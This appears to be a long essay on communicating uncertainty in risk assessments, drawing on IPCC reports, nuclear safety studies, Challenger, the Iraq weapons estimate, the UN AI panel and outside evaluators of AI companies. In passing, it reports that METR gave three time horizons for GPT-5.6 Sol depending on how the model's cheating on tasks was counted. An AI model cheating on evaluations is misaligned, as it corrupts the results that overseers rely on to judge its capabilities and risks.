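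Wintle and colleagues found a larger effect in 2019 with the American intelligence terms. They divided 924 people into four groups. 66% of answers matched the official meaning when the range appeared in brackets in the text, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", compared with 32% when readers had no guide. A table that readers could open with a click did not help substantially, nor did a note that appeared when they hovered over the term.

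The volunteers in all three experiments were mostly members of the public, not ministers or regulators, and the researchers measured readers' understanding but not their decisions. Some participants probably just copied a number from the sentence. But copying the right number is most of what an author wants from a reader, and the remedy adds only a few characters.

### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

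Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they expect the public to trust them less if they mention it. In 2020, van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments that tested this belief on a total of 5,780 people. Participants read a factual claim about a number, such as how many people were unemployed in Britain or how many tigers lived in India. They saw either a single figure, the figure with a numerical range, or the figure with a verbal hedge, such as a remark that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. One experiment took place on the BBC News website, with readers of a real article.

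People noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a range or in words. Their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. A plausible explanation is that a range shows how far off the figure might be, while "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess.

These claims were about present facts, and most of the ranges were modest, so the experiments don't show how people would react to a government that put the chance of a disaster at 0.1–10%. But they do make it harder to justify leaving out a range to preserve trust. Keeping quiet about uncertainty can also do harm, as the reassurances about British beef showed.

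### Will the Atlantic circulation collapse?

Readers can easily confuse likelihood with confidence, as the IPCC's 2021 finding on the Atlantic overturning circulation shows. The panel wrote that the circulation is "very likely" to weaken this century, and it had "medium confidence" that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. It added that a collapse, if it happened, would very likely cause abrupt changes in regional weather, including weaker monsoons in Africa and Asia and a drier Europe.

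The 2021 summary's sentence about collapse gives a confidence level but no likelihood, so it sets no upper limit on the chance of collapse. Two years earlier, the panel's special report on the oceans gave both. It called a collapse this century "very unlikely", meaning a chance of no more than 10%, with medium confidence.

A minister who mistakes confidence for likelihood might read the 2021 sentence as "it won't happen", or take "medium" to mean "about half" and think that a collapse is as likely as not. Future Earth's 2014 commentary *Medium confusion* had already warned that the panel's attention to language may not always make things much clearer.

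The reasons behind the rating would have been more useful to the minister. Climate models generally did not produce an abrupt collapse this century, but they may make the circulation too stable, and most of them left out meltwater from Greenland. The panel could have written:

> Our models show no abrupt collapse before 2100. They may underestimate the risk because most omit meltwater from Greenland, so we cannot give a reliable probability. A collapse would disrupt rainfall in Africa, Asia and Europe.

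Later research has not settled the question. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated from sea-surface temperatures that the circulation would collapse around the middle of the century, with a 95% interval of 2025 to 2095. Their method assumes that the circulation behaves like a simple mathematical model and that surface temperatures track it well. Ben-Yami and colleagues showed in 2024 that such estimates depend heavily on assumptions like these. When they varied the data and methods, the estimated date of collapse ranged from 2050 to 8065.

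In 2025 Baker and colleagues examined 34 climate models under extreme conditions and found that the circulation weakened but did not stop, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept part of it going. The same year, Drijfhout and colleagues looked at the smaller set of simulations that continue past 2100. They found that the northern part of the circulation eventually became extremely weak in all the simulations with very high emissions and in some with lower emissions.

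The 2021 finding may therefore be correct and still mislead, because a reader who sees only "before 2100" will not learn that the decision about emissions could determine whether the circulation fails in the following century. The wide spread of estimates also supports the panel's choice to give no probability, though not its choice to omit its reasons from the sentence.

### Disputes over the two scales

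Many critics accept that likelihood and confidence are different but doubt that the IPCC's authors keep them separate. In 2017, the philosopher Nicolas Wüthrich described two ways to interpret the scales. In the first, both scales measure how strongly to believe a finding, and authors use likelihood when they have numbers and confidence when they don't. In the second, authors use likelihood only to report what a study or model found, and confidence to show how strongly they believe it.

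The choice matters when a model gives a 95% probability but the authors have doubts about it. On the first interpretation, they should lower the term to "likely", as the panel did in 2013 with its model ranges for warming. On the second, they should write "extremely likely" and add "medium confidence". A reader who sees "likely (medium confidence)" can't tell whether the authors have already allowed for their doubts. If they have, the reader may discount the finding a second time.

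The people who wrote the panel's 2019 reports disagreed about how confidence relates to likelihood. One thought that "very confident" and "very likely" expressed similar levels of trust. Others held that every likelihood already implies high confidence in the model, and some wanted both ratings in each sentence. The team that assessed glaciers used "medium confidence" instead of a likelihood because its models were simple, but one member admitted that the team had not done this consistently.

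In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors from different disciplines. They gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", so even the people who write the reports let the confidence level change what the likelihood term meant. Physical scientists knew the guidance better than the other respondents and followed it more often.

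The choice of terms also depends on who writes the chapter. In the summaries of the three special reports from 2018 and 2019, confidence terms made up 79%, 94% and 98.5% of the uncertainty language. In the first report, 71% of all the likelihood terms were in one chapter, which nearly half of the report's authors from the physical science group worked on. Some authors said they had added ratings at the very end, under time pressure.

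Philosophers have a more basic worry about whether the percentages are frequencies or degrees of belief, a distinction Kaplan and Garrick drew. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier 2023) argues that the panel's likelihoods are not uniformly either one, because its authors use both classical and Bayesian statistics to produce them. Dethier suggests reading a likelihood modestly, as a score for how well the evidence fits a claim according to some method. If he is right, an economist who multiplies an IPCC likelihood by a cost to get an expected loss is assuming more than the panel established.

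*Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC, adds that the stylised wording makes reports hard for non-specialists to read. It also says that research such as anthropologists' small-scale studies is difficult to rate and so seldom leads to "key findings".

The system's defenders can reasonably answer some of these criticisms. Different subjects produce different evidence, so a chapter on social policy should use fewer probabilities than one on temperature. Nearly all the authors interviewed about the 2019 reports thought the system was reasonably effective, and the panel kept it unchanged after 2010 partly so that readers could compare successive reports. The system also needs two ratings, as the earlier example of two reactor assessors who both said "1%" showed.

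But none of this explains which interpretation authors should follow. One proposal is to link the scales through the width of the range. An author with medium confidence that the sea will rise by 60–100 cm and high confidence that it will rise by 40–200 cm could report both. Readers would then see how the doubt affects the numbers, and an engineer could choose the range that suits the decision. Mach and colleagues made a simpler proposal in 2017, to drop the confidence scale and rate "scientific understanding" on five levels.

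### The 2026 proposal for climate policy

The guidance also leaves authors to decide for themselves what "robust" evidence is. Miersch and Minx, in *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, complain that assessments of climate solutions often fall well short of the standards in the health sciences. Medical reviewers commonly use a system called GRADE, in which they judge a body of evidence on five points:

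- whether the studies are biased
- whether their results conflict
- whether they address the question directly
- how precise the results are
- whether unwelcome results are missing from the published record.

*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, January 2026) proposes an updated framework for rating evidence on policies that governments have already tried. Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 guidance, is a co-author. The paper recommends that assessment authors base confidence on systematic reviews, which search for and appraise studies by a published method, and keep a record that would let someone else reach the same rating. For topics without such reviews, it suggests intermediate steps.

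Suppose twelve studies of carbon taxes, nearly all from Europe, found that emissions fell by between 2% and 20%. An author might call this "medium evidence, high agreement" because every study found a fall. A point-by-point rating would also show an Indian official that the size of the effect is uncertain and that few of the studies concern countries like India.

The method suits policies whose results have been measured, so it is little help in rating findings about a collapse of the Atlantic circulation or anything else that has never happened. Authors would still have to rate those findings by judging theories and models.

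The IPCC has not decided whether to adopt any of this. Members of a steering committee wrote its *Background material* (2026) for workshops that February. The document, which the panel has not endorsed, still cites the 2010 note. The committee members describe GRADE as complementary to the note and say that a review of the panel's procedures is due. They also report that about as many new climate studies are now published each year as the panel assessed in its first four cycles combined, which makes a judgement based on an author's own reading harder to defend.

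They rule out using AI to assign the ratings, partly because research has found general-purpose language models overconfident. That finding is a good reason to check a model's ratings, but it is weak evidence that no model could help, particularly when human authors apply the scales so differently.

The IPCC (2026) expected the workshops' recommendations to guide the teams writing its next assessment. The IPCC (2026) invited experts to review the first draft of the physical science volume between 10 August and 2 October, so any new guidance would reach that volume's team partway through its work.

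### How uncertainty disappears on the way to the summary

A carefully worded finding can lose its qualifications when it is shortened for a summary. In the IPCC's 2019 report on the oceans, low-certainty terms were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summary. Scientists who wrote the special reports explained that space was short and that governments, which must approve each line, could fairly ask why they were being given findings that scientists had little confidence in. The scientists also often merged several claims from a chapter, each with its own rating, into one broad claim with a single rating.

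This filter is sensible for most subjects but harmful for catastrophes, where the worst outcomes are usually the least understood. Under the guidance, authors can include low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, and they have to justify doing so.

The best-documented failure of this kind is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent three years estimating the risks of American reactors. The study ran to more than 2,000 pages with its appendices, and most people knew it through a short executive summary. A table in the summary compared 100 nuclear plants with other hazards. It listed an accident killing at least 1,000 people as likely to happen about once in a million years, the same frequency as a meteorite strike that deadly.

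The comparison left out the uncertainty in its probabilities and the later deaths from cancer, both of which readers needed. Rasmussen's team thought its accident probabilities could be about five times too high or too low, so "once in a million years" could mean anything from once in 200,000 years to once in five million. The table also counted only people who died soon after the accident. In the worst accident the team calculated, about 3,300 people would die early, but cancer would kill around 1,500 more each year for perhaps thirty years, adding about 45,000 deaths, nearly fourteen times the early toll.

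After years of criticism, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, the group praised the method and wanted regulators to use it more. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed the study had "greatly understated" their error bounds. The reviewers found the calculations very hard to follow and called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report" that had lent itself to misuse.

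In January 1979 the Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. It did not reject the rest of the work, and it continued to support careful use of such methods.

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on. Lewis's group had complained that neither research nor regulation reflected this finding. The study's most useful result therefore did not need a precise probability, and the argument about meteorites had not drawn attention to it.

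### Rules for a summary

Anyone who writes a summary must leave most of the report out, and comparisons with familiar hazards do help readers grasp small numbers. Rasmussen's comparison could have kept its point and still been honest in three sentences:

> We estimate from our model that, across 100 plants, an accident would kill 1,000 or more people soon afterwards about once in a million years. The true rate could be at least five times higher or lower. We did not count later deaths from cancer, which could be many times more numerous.

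The same approach works for other findings. The writer should put the number beside the probability word, in the sentence rather than in an annex. A separate sentence should state the confidence level, what it applies to and the main reason for doubt, because a decision-maker can't learn from "medium confidence" alone what might be wrong or in which direction. Experiments support putting the number beside the word. The case for a separate confidence sentence rests on the American rule and on cases such as the Atlantic finding, and nobody seems to have tested it as thoroughly.

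The page that gives the headline estimate should also list what the estimate excludes. The IPCC's 2007 sea-level range and METR's 11.3-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol both mislead readers who see them without their caveats. If the summary compares two risks, it should count the same harms for both and state which figures come from records and which from a model.

A summary of catastrophic risks should also include at least one outcome that the authors understand poorly but that would change the decision if it were real. They can label it as poorly understood and say what evidence would make them more or less worried. Readers will take its absence to mean that the experts looked and found nothing, so leaving it out does not make the summary more reliable.

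The people who made an estimate should approve the sentence that reports it, and each sentence in the summary should point to the part of the report that supports it. Before publication, the assessing body can give the summary alone to a few people who resemble its intended readers and ask them how likely the event is, how sure the analysts are, and what the figure leaves out. If their answers differ from what the analysts would say, the summary needs rewriting, even if every word is correct.

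## Keeping evidence apart from authority

Readers often base their trust in a finding on who published it. But one official report can contain measurements, calculations, guesses and figures that a company supplied, all stated with the same confidence. A reader who can't tell them apart has to trust or distrust the whole report.

### Marking what each finding rests on

An assessing body could give each finding one of four labels:

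- *Measured*: someone observed it in a record, an experiment or a test.
- *Modelled*: it follows from a calculation, and holds only if the model's assumptions do.
- *Judged*: experts estimated it.
- *Reported by an interested party*: it comes from someone who gains or loses by what readers believe, and nobody independent has checked it.

The authors would name the source in each case and record any dissent. A report for a port city might contain the paragraph below. The port, its barrier and the authors' disagreement are invented, but the other figures are real.

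> *Measured:* The IPCC found that the world's seas rose about 20 cm between 1901 and 2018. *Modelled:* Under very high emissions, it projects a likely rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100, not counting a rapid break-up of the ice sheets. *Judged:* In a 2019 study, 22 ice-sheet experts together gave a 5% chance that the ice sheets alone would add more than 178 cm by 2100 if the world warms by 5°C. *Reported by an interested party:* The company that built the port's barrier claims it will withstand a rise of 1.5 metres. No outside engineer has checked this. *Dissent:* Two of our nine authors would plan for less than a metre, because they doubt the ice can break up so quickly.

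A city engineer can now see that the only statement about the barrier comes from the firm that built it, and that the case for a higher barrier depends on expert judgement.

The labels don't rank findings from best to worst. A measurement can be irrelevant to the question, and an interested party may be right and have the best data. Many findings need two labels. METR's time horizons, for example, are estimated in hours by fitting a curve to measured success rates.

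A label is most useful if people copy it along with the finding. Once an official body has repeated a company's figure, later writers can cite the official body instead, and the figure appears to have independent support. Nobody has tested this scheme, so the argument for it relies mainly on past failures.

### Two estimates of the space shuttle's safety

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. In a personal appendix to its report, he wrote that people at NASA estimated the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lowest. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and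 expect to lose only one.

Feynman then asked what each figure was based on. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman accepted that mature rockets fail less often and that careful inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he thought 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. NASA officials argued that those rockets had carried no crew and that, because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

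He found a similar spread in estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would make a mission fail:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance per mission |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA's managers | 1 in 100,000 |

The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, and Feynman saw no grounds in this record for putting the chance of failure below 1 in 500. In a later memoir he described a NASA document that calculated the managers' figure from tiny probabilities for individual parts, such as a one in ten million chance that a certain pipe would burst. He concluded that someone had chosen those numbers to produce the total.

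The shuttle's 24 flights without a loss could not settle the argument, because that record had a 79% chance of happening even if the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight. Readers therefore had to compare the evidence behind the figures, and anyone who trusted the most senior source would have picked the least accurate estimate. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. A later NASA analysis estimated the risk of the early flights at closer to 1 in 10, so the engineers were probably too optimistic as well.

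The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost because a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C) because cold might stop the seals from working. Thiokol's managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice. The senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the objection, and the commission that investigated the accident thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

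The engineers could not quantify the danger, but they had better evidence than they used. The discussion covered only the flights with damaged seals, and those showed no clear link between damage and temperature. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of about twenty warmer ones.

### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

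In October 2002, American intelligence agencies completed a classified National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in less than three weeks. The CIA published an unclassified paper on the same subject a few days later, shortly before Congress voted to authorise war. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

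Much of the doubt in the classified version did not reach the public one:

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, but "little specific information" on the stockpile | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
| Nuclear programme | The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons | All intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons |
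| Imported aluminium tubes | The Energy Department and the State Department's bureau thought they were probably not for enriching uranium | "Some" specialists think they are for conventional weapons |
| Small unmanned aircraft | The Air Force's intelligence chief doubted that Iraq had designed them mainly to spread biological agents | No dissent |

The word "some" hid the fact that those who disagreed about the tubes included the Energy Department, which employed the government's leading specialists in the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The specialists' opinion deserved more weight than a count of agencies would give it. The public paper also dropped phrases such as "we assess", which made judgements look like facts. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised these changes and found that most of the classified estimate's main judgements either overstated the evidence or were not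 supported by it.

Recording dissent would not have exposed every error. No agency disputed that Iraq had biological weapons, and the estimate stated this with high confidence. Its account of mobile weapons factories came largely from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had not been able to question. He admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up. A label such as "judged, mainly from one source we have not questioned" would have shown readers how weak the evidence was, even though the agencies agreed.

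American agencies have since adopted rules with a similar purpose. Directive 203, which also defines their likelihood terms, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. But labels only help people who read them. The *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read the full classified estimate, so a dissent deep inside it was of little use to most senators.

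### Who decides how much evidence is enough

In principle, the assessing body establishes what could happen, how likely it is and how strong the evidence is. The decision-maker then chooses how much risk to accept and what to spend on reducing it. The Brookhaven physicists took on the decision-maker's role when they called their collider's safety margin "comfortable", because physics can't determine what margin the public should find comfortable.

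Some philosophers argue that scientists cannot avoid such choices. In 1953 Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be, so showing that a drug is free of poison should require more evidence than showing that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*.

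For example, if wrongly calling a drug safe would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly calling it dangerous, an assessor who wants to minimise expected harm should call it safe only when the chance of danger is below 1%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. The same evidence can therefore lead to different conclusions, depending on a value judgement about how bad each mistake would be.

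One answer is that scientists should report the probability and let someone else apply the threshold. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a 3% chance has still accepted the hypothesis that the chance is 3%. Heather Douglas strengthened the argument in 2000 by showing that scientists make such choices long before the final report. Over twelve years, three groups of pathologists examined slides of rat livers from the same study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and counted different numbers of tumours. Classing borderline cases as tumours raises more false alarms but misses fewer real dangers, and any probability calculated from the counts depends on how those cases were classed.

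Gregor Betz replied in 2013 that scientists can hedge their findings until no reasonable person would dispute them. An assessor who can't establish that a barrier has a 3% chance of failing may be able to establish that the chance is between 1% and 20%, or only that failure is possible. The decision-maker then has a statement that doesn't depend on the assessor's values and can apply his own to it.

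Betz's proposal works well for wording a finding, and it resembles the ladder of forms that Parker and Risbey recommend. But too much hedging can make a finding useless, and someone has to decide which doubts are too small to mention. Douglas's example is also difficult for Betz, because pathologists have to classify thousands of cells and can't hedge each classification. They can publish the count under both a strict and a generous definition, and show whether the difference matters. METR similarly published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of treating cheating. Assessors can't do this for every choice, so they should do it for those that change the conclusion.

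### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The IPCC divides the work differently, because governments approve its summaries for policymakers sentence by sentence. *Uncertainty* describes the 2021 session on the physical science report. Saudi Arabia's delegate objected to the word "unequivocally" in the headline statement on human influence. The authors insisted that it was a fact, and the delegates agreed to refer to warming of the "atmosphere, ocean, and land" rather than of the "climate system". Germany's delegate wanted stronger wording elsewhere and asked why it was only "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean. The authors explained that natural variability could be large in the near term.

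The chapter argues that the Saudi delegation used the panel's uncertainty language to slow the meeting down and cast doubt on statements that were hard to quantify. Any system for grading evidence, including provenance labels, can be misused this way, because a government that dislikes a finding can keep demanding more qualifications.

Scientists attend the session and must confirm that each change is consistent with the underlying report, so it is hard for governments to insert a false statement but much easier for them to remove a true one. In 2014 Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had cut almost 75% of the text in the matching part of the summary. His chapter remained intact, but few ministers read the chapters. The benefit of giving governments this power is that they find it difficult to disown a summary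 their own delegates approved.

### The UN panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, published its first report in July, four months after its first meeting. Its 40 members serve as individuals. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The report describes itself as "a broad consensus" and states that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The panel also has a mandate to document scientific disagreement and to stay "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

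The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* does not define a scale for confidence or likelihood, so readers have only ordinary words such as "may" and "likely" to judge how certain its claims are. The UN's page for the report gives the central warning as "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities", also without a confidence level. The report contains no dissenting notes, so readers cannot tell which of the 40 members disagree with which points.

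It does have a useful section on seven areas in which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". One is the use of AI by non-state groups to make biological or chemical weapons, where the extent of the risk is "poorly understood". But the executive summary doesn't mention this gap when it lists biotechnology among the ways novices might misuse AI and warns of catastrophic outcomes. The panel handles economics better. It presents forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output, and states the assumptions on which they differ.

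Sources are harder to identify. The panel writes that AI developers "reportedly" use AI to generate 75% of their new code, but a reader has to look up the reference to learn who reported it. The panel also comes close to prescribing policy when it calls AI agents a change that "demands action" and writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems.

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make some of the same criticisms. They note that the panel warns about companies testing their own AI models but relies heavily on evidence from those companies and people close to them. They want the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, show competing views and use calibrated confidence language. They also point out that the report has no declarations of individual members' interests.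 The UN requires members to disclose their interests, but readers can't use those disclosures if they stay private. Dignum declares her own interest, which is that she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. He says the panel's rules are sparse because developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding it, richer countries strongly opposed this, and the two sides settled on a vague resolution that left the working methods open.

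Other designs make more room for disagreement. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* sets out principles for the review that Bengio also leads. These require the writers to explain where and why experts disagree, and let them note dissenting views when attempts at consensus fail. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) also proposed notes of dissent for the UN panel, along with an advisory council that could change the report's wording by a two-thirds majority. Such a council would have introduced some of the IPCC's political filtering.

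The UN panel wrote its first report in about three months, and a confidence scale takes time to agree on and apply. The panel could start with its executive summary, where a grade and a label for each main finding would take up little space.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

The UN panel observes that the companies being evaluated largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mostly receive the results those companies choose to share. Jackson and colleagues likewise argue that AI risk modelling needs independent evaluation, with tiers of disclosure for sensitive details.

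In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory third-party testing in four areas of risk, with a government agency able to block dangerous models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook for the AI age* reports. In September he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI promised to do something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

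Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access:

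| Tier | What evaluators see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | What they need for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | Evaluators, apart from narrowly defined redactions |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees | Evaluators, apart from narrowly defined redactions |

If a company can block critical reviews, a larger share of published reviews will be favourable, so readers can learn less from each favourable one. METR's position is stronger because Anthropic can't veto its findings and METR can publicly dispute a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

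According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos de IA* (2026), Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert, financially and operationally independent, well informed and free to publish. Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike banks, which can't choose their regulators, Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators, and Reuters reports that experts worry about independence for this reason. Reuters also reports that both companies had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. The day before Anthropic announced the scheme, METR had asked developers for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about the limits on access.

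For now, a developer's statement about its own safety should keep the label "reported by an interested party" until an outsider has checked it. If METR has checked it, the reader should also learn what METR could not see.

### When to defer to experts

A minister has neither the time nor the training to examine most of the evidence herself. Even to use a provenance label, she has to trust that whoever wrote "measured" used the word honestly. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that relying on experts is often more rational than thinking for oneself. People who reject expert bodies do not usually turn to better evidence. An industry with a stake in the outcome can also manufacture dissent, as tobacco companies did. A note of dissent should therefore give the number of dissenters, their reasons and their interests, so that readers don't mistake two objectors for half the profession.

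An expert body's endorsement is evidence for a claim if the body would probably have withheld it had the claim been false. Suppose a regulator approves 95% of safe reactor designs and 5% of unsafe ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that a design is safe by 19. If political pressure led it to approve 90% of unsafe designs, its approval would multiply the odds by only about 1.06. The regulator's name and legal powers would be the same in both cases, so a minister needs to know how often it has refused approval and whether anyone can punish it for refusing. Few bodies that assess catastrophic risks have a long enough record to show this, so it is more important to see their evidence.

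In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small, unrepresentative group with concentrated funding had shaped research on human extinction and the collapse of civilisation around its own moral views, including the belief that humanity should aim for a vast, technologically advanced future. Those views influence what researchers count as an existential catastrophe, and therefore which dangers they study. Cremer and Kemp wanted more varied researchers and more democratic control over decisions about such risks. Tucker and colleagues similarly ask why the UN panel's report gives so much attention to the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which match the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, and so little to the harms of existing AI systems.

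The criticism is strongest when applied to the choice of questions. Training in virology doesn't qualify anyone to decide whether the collapse of democracy is as bad as a million deaths. The criticism is weaker when applied to estimates. A more diverse panel may notice an assumption that like-minded specialists share, but it won't necessarily judge the strength of an ice sheet more accurately. An assessing body can consult the public and a wide range of disciplines when it defines the risks, and ask specialists to estimate them. It should also publish its reasons for leaving a risk out, because readers will have no estimate of that risk to dispute.

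## Using uncertain findings in decisions

A decision-maker who receives an honest range instead of a single figure still has to decide whether to license the reactor or release the AI model. Knowing the uncertainty helps only if it changes what she does. She might demand a larger safety margin, choose an option she can reverse, agree in advance what would make her change course, or pay for research before committing. Warnings that aren't tied to such a step are easy to ignore. Before 2020, a British assessment warned that pandemics much worse than the scenario it described were possible, but officials kept planning for that scenario.

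### Why officials ask for a single figure

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact findings that the evidence can't support. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office's predictions of what proposed American laws will cost. In March 2017 the office predicted that a bill to repeal parts of President Obama's health reform would cut federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. As Manski (2018) describes in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, the office admitted that nobody could easily predict how states, insurers and employers would respond, but it gave no range. Journalists and politicians from both parties largely treat the office's figures as fact.

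Officials have practical reasons not to report uncertainty. In 1963 the economist Oskar Morgenstern suggested that statistical agencies feared losing their funding if Congress learned how inexact their numbers were. A former director of the budget office told Manski that he expected Congress to be highly displeased if the office expressed uncertainty in its predictions.

Manski also considers some better defences of single figures. He finds that people differ widely in how well they cope with uncertainty, so the claim that the public can't cope is a poor reason to hide it from everyone. He accepts that one figure makes a decision simpler, and that a shared figure can help people coordinate. Legislators could hardly negotiate a budget if each used a different estimate. But if the shared figure is wrong, they will all base their decisions on the same error. He suggests that the office publish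 a low and a high estimate, and keep a central figure if Congress needs one.

False precision also leads institutions to overlook useful options. A government that believes vaccine A will work best may order only vaccine A. If it knows that nobody can tell which vaccine will work best, it can order some of each, so that one failure doesn't leave it with nothing. It can also then learn which works better.

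Institutions need to measure uncertainty as well as admit it. Manski wrote in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* that people recognised the uncertainties about the disease, its spread and the public's behaviour, but did not measure them well. A minister who hears only that a forecast is "very uncertain" can't work out which policies would still succeed if the forecast were wrong.

### When a plant both passes and fails

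Suppose a regulator requires the yearly probability of a serious accident at a plant to be below 1 in 10,000. The analysts are unsure of the true probability. Their median estimate is 3 in 100,000, and their 95th percentile is ten times higher. If their uncertainty is lognormal, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is ln(10)/1.645 ≈ 1.40, and the mean is

3 × e^(1.40²/2) ≈ 8 in 100,000

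| Measure | Accidents per 100,000 years | Against a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3 | Passes |
| Mean | 8 | Passes |
| 95th percentile | 30 | Fails |

There is about a one in five chance that the true probability is above the limit. Whether the plant passes therefore depends on which measure the rule uses, and a rule that requires only "below 1 in 10,000" does not specify one.

The median is a poor choice for catastrophes because it does not reflect how bad the upper tail is. If the 95th percentile were 20 times the median instead of 10, the median would still be 3, but the mean would rise to about 16 and the plant would fail a rule based on the mean. Such a rule gives the operator a reason to reduce the uncertainty. However, the mean depends heavily on the upper tail, for which there is usually the least evidence.

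A regulator who wants to be 95% sure that the plant meets the limit should use the 95th percentile. This is more cautious, but it could block a new design that is probably very safe because it has no operating record. The choice depends on how much worse it is to approve a dangerous plant than to reject a safe one, so it belongs to the decision-maker. She should make it before she sees the results, or the applicant will argue for whichever measure the plant passes. Benford and colleagues similarly argue that scientists can give officials a plain yes or no on food safety once the officials have defined the level of certainty that "safe" requires.

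### How American nuclear regulators decide

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally uses the mean from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* that most of the NRC's limits are meant to be compared with mean values. In typical assessments the mean falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles, so it is more cautious than the median. In the example above it is at about the 76th percentile.

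The regulator's staff place each result in one of four regimes: well below the limit, closer to it, very close to it, or clearly above it. The closer the result is to the limit, the more justification they want. They choose the regime using the mean, even if the 95th percentile falls in a worse one. The plant in the example would not fail because of its 95th percentile, but its mean is close enough to the limit that the staff would probably ask for strong justification.

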